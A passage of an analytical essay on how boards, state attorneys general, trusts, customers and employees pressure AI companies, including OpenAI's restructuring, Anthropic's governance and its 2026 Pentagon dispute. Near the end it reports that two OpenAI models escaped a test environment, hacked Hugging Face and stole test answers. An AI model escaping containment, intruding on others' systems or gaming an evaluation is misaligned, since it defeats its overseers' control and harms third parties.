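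The episode is only indirect evidence of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The WilmerHale review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety. Employees might accept a two-month delay to a model, since it would threaten them much less than losing their chief executive overnight. But a board that can't dismiss a chief executive will find it hard to restrain one who is determined to go ahead.

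### The attorneys general and the restructuring

The non-profit still legally controlled OpenAI after Altman returned, which made it harder for the company to raise money. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI and could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. Under a deal agreed with SoftBank in spring 2025, a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would own shares in the corporation and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control it.

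OpenAI needed at least the tacit consent of two state attorneys general. A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give away what it owns, so the state's attorney general may sue on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had this power because the non-profit was incorporated in Delaware, and California's, Rob Bonta, had it because the non-profit operated and held its assets in California. Both had begun asking questions by the end of 2024.

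Opponents of the plan could therefore appeal to both attorneys general. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging them to keep the non-profit in control. A coalition of more than 60 non-profit organisations petitioned Bonta, largely out of concern that the charity would receive too little for what it gave up. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In March a federal judge had refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, but the suit still brought out evidence, including Sutskever's testimony about 2023.

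On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The evidence that outside pressure caused this change is stronger than for most pressure campaigns. OpenAI had already published the plan it preferred, and its investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring, so it had little reason to concede unless it feared a legal fight. It is harder to tell how much credit belongs to the officials and how much to the campaigners, because the officials were already looking into the matter when the open letter appeared.

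The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on profit, so an investor whose $10 million became $3 billion would now keep all of it. The campaigners had helped preserve the charity's control, but the charity gave up its claim to everything above the caps. That claim would have been worth most if OpenAI became as rich as its founders imagined.

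### Conditions on safety and control

The attorneys general wrote their conditions into formal agreements. Stokel-Walker reports that under California's memorandum of understanding, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under Delaware's terms, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

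This goes much further than the AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta. OpenAI's committee has a veto, which Northgate's biologists lacked, and an attorney general could go to court if the company ignored it.

The foundation's directors may still be reluctant to use their power, because many of them also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote. Aprill considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants.

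The committee also comes late in the process. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to oppose a decision that management has made or is about to make. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often it tries. Aprill pointed out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself, and a committee could get its way through a private warning. The attorneys general clearly obtained a concession, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how OpenAI releases its models.

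The conditions also don't remove the pressures the board faced in 2023. Employees can still leave, and OpenAI still needs other companies' computers and investors' money. If the committee halted a model and most of the staff threatened to resign, an attorney general could defend the committee's legal authority but couldn't make the researchers stay. A halt would be most likely to last if the committee had explained its reasons to staff beforehand.

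### Anthropic's trust

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic. They made it a public benefit corporation with the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That status protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. But members of the public cannot enforce the purpose, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the competing interests. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

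Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to represent the wider public, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as independent people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has five seats. Zinner, who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

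Anthropic's trust had four trustees when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee, but if trustees can expect to move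 into well-paid jobs at Anthropic, they are less independent of the company than they appear.

Anthropic went public with five kinds of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
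| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

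Under this structure, Anthropic can take money from its largest backers without giving them a vote at general meetings. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company after the listing and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting shares. The founders' share carries the right to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

### Can the trust control the board?

The trust's four seats are a majority of the seven-member board, but it fully controls only three of them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes an exception for one "designated" director. If the trust nominates this director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that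 committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the employees side with the founders, the founders could have four seats and the trust three. Mowshowitz therefore reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

There is a reasonable case for the exception. OpenAI's directors learned how their staff felt only after dismissing the chief executive. At Anthropic, trustees who wanted a majority against the founders' wishes might have to win over the staff first, and a decision the staff had endorsed would be less likely to end in mass resignations. Employees may also know more about a model's dangers than a trustee with a background in, say, central banking. But employees also own shares, and the 2023 share sale gave OpenAI's staff a good financial reason to back the chief executive.

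A vacant board seat can also weaken the trust. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because one of its directors had resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the board could therefore split three to three, and that under the charter then in force the chief executive generally broke ties. While the seat was vacant, Dario Amodei could have won a vote against all three directors the trust had chosen if the other two supported him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

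Even a firm majority on the board would need a way to influence the decision to release a model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee consisting of two of the trust's directors. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. For an ordinary release, its main power is to replace directors, which is slow and drastic.

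Money might limit the trust more than the votes do. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it, so an unhappy investor can't quickly leave it short of cash. But it also has to pay about $70.7 billion within a year, nearly all for computing, as part of existing commitments of roughly $900 billion. Google had still to provide up to $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie funding to revenue targets. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but finds no sign that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. If directors wanted to delay a model for six months, Anthropic could probably pay its bills in the meantime. A lasting slowdown would be harder to afford, because Anthropic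 has ordered its computing in the expectation that revenue will keep growing.

### How each power can end

The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven are members of their company for a period of 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The draft also allowed for successors to the founders, so the share might outlast most of the original seven. Each founder has pledged to donate 80 per cent of their holding, but by Lichtenberg's account they could donate 98 per cent and keep control. The seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so the pledged donations would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and control of 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

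If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A divided group of founders is therefore much weaker than a single founder with the same number of votes. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace most of the directors.

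The trust's share has no expiry date. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic could convert it into an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. However, the trust also has its own agreement, and loops complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had not published it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a fail-safe that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

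If that rule still applies and counts votes in the same way as a general shareholder vote, nobody can use it without the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. The founders would also need some votes from the public, which holds the other 49.9 per cent through Class A shares. If the threshold is 75 per cent, the founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the public's votes. Investors who wanted faster releases might be glad to provide them. The founders could therefore stop investors from removing the trust, or join with them to remove it.

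### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic's founders say the structure protects the mission. They told investors that their decisions might conflict with the company's short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. As examples, they cited Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic first offered only to a limited group, and image and video generators, which they had chosen not to build. Shareholders could no longer overturn such choices. The founders' share also pays them nothing, and because seven people share the vote, one person's ambition or bad judgement is less likely to decide everything.

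A less generous reading of the same facts is that the founders have protected themselves from everyone. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the founders had any extra votes, which they acquired only with the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the plan is meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. If Anthropic had wanted only to keep investors from overriding the mission, it could have given the 50.1 per cent to the trust. Instead, it gave the votes to its own managers and put one of those managers on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of director. The founders also helped to select the first trustees, who have chosen their successors. Frazier called the reliance on a handful of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

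The founders can argue against giving the trust a majority of both the board and the general vote. Its five trustees would then answer to nobody, and they would know less about the technology than the people they supervised, whereas two centres of power can correct each other's mistakes. This is a good argument for giving some votes to someone other than the trust, but not specifically for giving them to management.

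Only a clash between the founders and the trust could settle the question, because the founders would win against the investors under either reading. For example, testers might find that a new Claude model gives real help with making a virus, but the founders might still want to release the model because they believe filters will contain the danger. If three of the trust's directors voted to delay and the designated director voted with the founders, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. The trustees might then try to replace that director with someone who would vote for the delay.

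If the nominating committee approved the replacement and the founders accepted the delay, the founders would have given up something valuable to a body they could have fought. That would be strong evidence that the structure protects the mission. If the committee refused and the founders campaigned among employees to keep their ally, the structure would be protecting the founders, even if they turned out to be right about the filters. The public would have a fair chance of finding out which had happened, because Anthropic, as a listed company, must report a director's removal within four business days and would struggle to keep a vote of its whole staff secret.

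## Customers: the Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Customers can put pressure on a company even when its founders hold enough votes to overrule other shareholders. In early 2026, customers pressed two AI companies in opposite directions. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

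### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

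Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might buy location records from a data broker and have a model search them for patterns in the lives of millions of people, which would take more analysts than it could ever hire.

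Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. If an official had used Claude to track protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press, if at all.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

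Officials objected to giving a supplier a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. No army would want to make such a call in the middle of a battle. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. But a promise to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does, and the government interprets much of the law that applies to its own secret programmes.

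On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, since using the Act would imply that the Pentagon needed a product it was threatening to label too dangerous to use.

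Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

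The Pentagon applied far more pressure than an ordinary dissatisfied customer can. If it had only cancelled its agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. Under Hegseth's announcement, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to write payroll software would have had to stop using Claude or lose its military orders. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

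Cibralic and colleagues had hoped that large purchasers would write safety criteria into their contracts, but the Pentagon used its contracts to remove such criteria. Large purchasers can use their buying power for or against safety, and the biggest one also makes and enforces the rules for its suppliers.

### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* recounts. Sam Altman presented the deal as protecting the same two principles, but the extract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the limit would loosen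 if the department relaxed its policy.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and to keep engineers with security clearances involved. This could protect people better than Anthropic's contractual promise, because a filter can block a request that a contract only forbids. But it would only work if the filters detected surveillance and OpenAI was willing to block an important customer that insisted its request was lawful.

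Critics quickly noticed that the wording on surveillance left room for the government to buy Americans' personal data from brokers, which is often legal. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covered commercially acquired personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a further change to the contract to use the models. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

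### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A military procurement statute that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Lin blocks the label and Trump's order | 8 April: three appeal judges leave the label in force |
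| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

In their April decision, the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that they still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

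In August Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned of hidden back doors, but by August the government had backed away from that claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on military systems. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that attacked it in the press. Lin thought the officials' conduct showed that they did not fear sabotage, because they had kept negotiating after choosing the label and later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

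On 3 September, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The label under the 2018 law was still in force, because that law was the subject of the Washington case.

Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain risk label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of their status.

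On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

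### What the Pentagon got

Even a complete victory in court would not bring back Anthropic's military customer. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and it had been doing so for months. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the move to competitors was about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini going onto classified networks. By 11 September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

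The change also hurt the government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the NSA could no longer use Anthropic's Mythos 5. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence partners were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up cyberattacks. A buyer that can't easily replace a product has less power over its supplier, which may be why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos while calling the company a risk.

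The Pentagon failed to get a concession from Anthropic, but it got models with fewer supplier restrictions from other companies. Kaplan's argument about a pause by one company also applies here. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of use that Anthropic considered unsafe, but the military could still use other companies' models for them. If a rival's model is less reliable than Claude at telling a soldier from a civilian, the refusal could have increased the danger. The refusal also turned a private contract negotiation into a public argument, which gave employees at the rival companies something specific to demand.

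### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a competitor would give in first. They asked their executives to join in refusing the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. The letter was an attempt by employees to solve a collective-action problem, since the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternative suppliers if all three companies refused.

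By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed. By 2 March close to 900 had signed, nearly 800 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI. The organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies and let them withhold their names from the public.

The letter failed in its main aim within hours, when OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract on the evening of 27 February. The small number of participants helps to explain why. About 100 of OpenAI's several thousand employees made a request without threatening anything, whereas nearly all of its staff had threatened to leave in 2023. At Google, 800 people were less than half a per cent of the workforce. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, did resign over the contract on 7 March.

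More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in a brief to Judge Lin. They argued that the limits developers build into their contracts and systems are a vital safeguard while no law covers these uses. A group of employees filed a brief in the Washington case on 13 March, according to Clearinghouse. It was one of about a dozen filed there for Anthropic that month, including briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees supported Anthropic in both cases, and it won one and lost the other, so the results are little evidence of whether the briefs mattered. The briefs did show a judge that some employees of Anthropic's competitors thought its limits were reasonable.

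### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees had won a similar fight eight years earlier. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. When staff found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter in spring 2018 asking Google to leave "the business of war". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned.

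In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and it kept its word. A week after the announcement, it published a set of AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Judged by what Google promised and did, this is one of the clearest successes AI employees have had.

It did much less to change what the military could do. The Pentagon continued Maven through other contractors, and the data-analysis company Palantir became one of the most important. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons and surveillance, Google removed it from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By June 2026 the Pentagon was putting Gemini onto classified networks.

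Google had little to lose by giving in to its staff in 2018. Its share of the Maven work was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and AI researchers were so scarce that losing a few dozen would have hurt the company. By 2026 the possible contracts were much larger, Google had many more AI researchers, and the government had just shown what it might do to a supplier that refused. Nothing in the 2018 pledge required Google to keep it under those conditions. A contract with an outside body, or a rule that only shareholders could change, would have been harder to drop, though Google's founders could have outvoted all the other shareholders on such a rule.

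### How many people left ChatGPT

QuitGPT began before the Pentagon contract. Its organisers first objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. The contract brought the campaign a much bigger audience but also added another complaint, so OpenAI could not end the boycott with any single step.

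The most widely repeated number came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. It found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. The figure measures the change in daily uninstalls, not the share of users who deleted the app. If 10,000 people had deleted it on Friday, 39,500 would have deleted it on Saturday. Someone who deletes the app may still pay for ChatGPT and use it in a browser.

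QuitGPT published totals of its own, which ranged from 700,000 to 2.5 million at different times. They counted people who said they had taken some action, which could mean cancelling a subscription but could also mean signing up on the website or sharing a post. Nobody outside the campaign could check them. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users at the time, so a middle figure of 1.5 million would be

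1.5 million / 900 million = 0.17 per cent

Even the highest total comes to less than 0.3 per cent.

Weekly users are a poor measure of the financial damage, though, because most pay nothing. OpenAI also reported about 50 million paying subscribers, and it would have lost 3 per cent of them if all 1.5 million participants had been subscribers who cancelled. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, so the loss would have been about 1.8 per cent of revenue. That is a generous upper estimate, since many participants were surely free users or had only shared a post, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public would notice a loss of that size.

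### What the card data show

The best evidence on how people buy AI services comes from Egan and three other economists, who used anonymised credit and debit card records covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. The data leave out free users and business customers. In April 2026, two months after the boycott took off, about 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for at least one of the four big services, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. About 2.4 per cent of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic.

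Providers kept between 20 and 45 per cent of their customers after a year. Even if OpenAI kept 45 per cent of its 50 million subscribers, it would lose about 2.3 million a month and replace them with new ones. QuitGPT's 1.5 million would then equal roughly three weeks of ordinary cancellations, which makes the boycott look smaller still. The comparison is rough, because it applies American data to the whole world and people who have subscribed for years leave less often than new customers.

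Data from YipitData, a company that analyses consumers' receipts, suggest slower turnover but a similar conclusion. It followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025 for six months, a period that included the boycott. At the end, 80.4 per cent of those who didn't also pay for Claude were still subscribers, compared with 72.5 per cent of those who paid for both. People who already had Claude could drop ChatGPT and still have a chatbot, which might explain the gap, but they may also have been more likely to change services anyway. YipitData cautions that it may have missed some cancellations, which would overstate retention, and that the comparison doesn't show that Claude caused anyone to leave.

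Claude clearly gained customers. Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April, according to *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the economists' findings. Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million US consumers, found a smaller increase, 75 per cent between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

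The timing of these gains doesn't fit the boycott well. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise in new subscribers from late January through February, but OpenAI didn't announce its Pentagon contract until the evening of 27 February. Most of that rise therefore came before anyone could have been angry about the contract. Some of it may have been support for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which was already in the news. Anthropic had also released Claude 4.6, a new generation of models, and run a much-discussed advertising campaign. The monthly data can't separate these causes.

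Claude's new customers also did not necessarily come from ChatGPT. An app-store study summarised in the University of Maryland's *Cybersecurity Budgeting* covered seven AI assistants up to December 2025. It found that big product launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, and it found little sign that assistants took users from one another. Egan and colleagues, however, found that paying customers switch more around major releases. Both results could hold if free users mostly add apps while paying users choose between them.

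### Does easy switching help a boycott?

Egan and colleagues estimated a model of consumer demand for AI services and found that consumers are very sensitive to price. They care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it, and they increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

A ChatGPT boycott looks promising to campaigners at first, because a subscriber can switch to Claude in five minutes and give up very little. When two products are similar in quality and price, even a weak moral preference can decide which one a person buys. If millions of people had such a preference, a company would have to take it seriously.

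But people can come back just as easily. Someone who left ChatGPT on principle in March may return in June for a better OpenAI model, and will again give up very little by switching. OpenAI can also replace boycotters cheaply when other customers care so much about price. Suppose a 1 per cent price cut brings in 2 per cent more subscribers. OpenAI could then make up for losing 3 per cent of its subscribers with a cut of about 1.5 per cent, or 30 cents on a $20 plan.

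Easy switching therefore makes a boycott quick to start and hard to sustain. It would be most effective as a short threat with a demand that the company could meet within days, such as changing a clause in a contract. QuitGPT instead became a standing campaign against OpenAI. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that it was still urging people to leave in June, by then over concerns about the company's power and future plans. Such a campaign can still damage a company's reputation, and research on other industries suggests that boycotts mostly work this way. But by June OpenAI had little to gain from any particular concession.

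The boycotters also had few alternatives. Google and OpenAI were both supplying the Pentagon, so anyone who wanted a chatbot from a frontier company with Anthropic's two limits had to choose Claude. Business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, could have put more money behind either side than people on $20 plans, but there was no comparable movement among them.

### Who changed what

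OpenAI amended its contract three days after announcing it, almost certainly in part because of outside pressure. The boycott, the staff letter and the criticism from lawyers all peaked over the same weekend, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The amendment closed a gap concerning commercially bought data, a technical point that critics of the contract had raised and that Anthropic had worried about for months. QuitGPT was asking people to leave ChatGPT, and few people would do that over how a procurement contract defines surveillance. Specialist critics therefore probably determined what changed, while the boycott and the unhappy staff made Altman want to change something quickly.

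The boycott did not make OpenAI give up the contract or tighten the clause on autonomous weapons. It may have contributed to Claude's growth, which would have rewarded Anthropic for refusing. That reward could matter more in the long run than the harm to OpenAI, because a company that expects to gain customers by keeping a limit has a reason to keep it. On the available data, though, a good new model seems to explain the growth at least as well.

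Anthropic's rivals had the largest effect on what the Pentagon could do. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, Hegseth would have had to accept some limits, rely on weaker models or try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act. Because they were willing to supply him, he could punish Anthropic and still modernise his department's software. "We Will Not Be Divided" identified the right problem, but its signatories couldn't make their employers cooperate.

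The courts affected how much an AI company risks by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin's injunction in March stopped the government from forcing every defence contractor to abandon Anthropic, the part of the punishment that could have crippled the company. Without the injunction, Amodei might have had to choose between his two limits and a large part of Anthropic's business. The September ruling in Washington makes refusing riskier. If the full court lets it stand, the Pentagon can legally treat a restriction on military use as grounds for a blacklisting, and lawyers for the next AI company that wants such a restriction may advise it not to ask for one.

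## Employees together: the Pacing the Frontier statement

In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees tried to get rival companies to refuse the Pentagon the same two uses of AI, but they failed within hours. Five months later, on 28 July 2026, staff at the same companies tried another way around the collective-action problem. Their short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI, by agreement across companies or countries.

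This was their only request. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work of designing their successors, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and that there was not yet a way to slow down together. They didn't call for an immediate pause, propose a particular tool or promise to do anything themselves. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

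### The Hugging Face incident

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

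One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The US government had spent the previous two months restricting new releases, and Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Rules about releases don't restrict models that a company uses only in-house, which is also where companies would automate their own research. Any tool for pacing that research would have to cover what companies do internally.

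The incident probably led some people to sign the statement. It is less likely to have started the effort, because a week is very little time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 names at rival companies.

### Who signed

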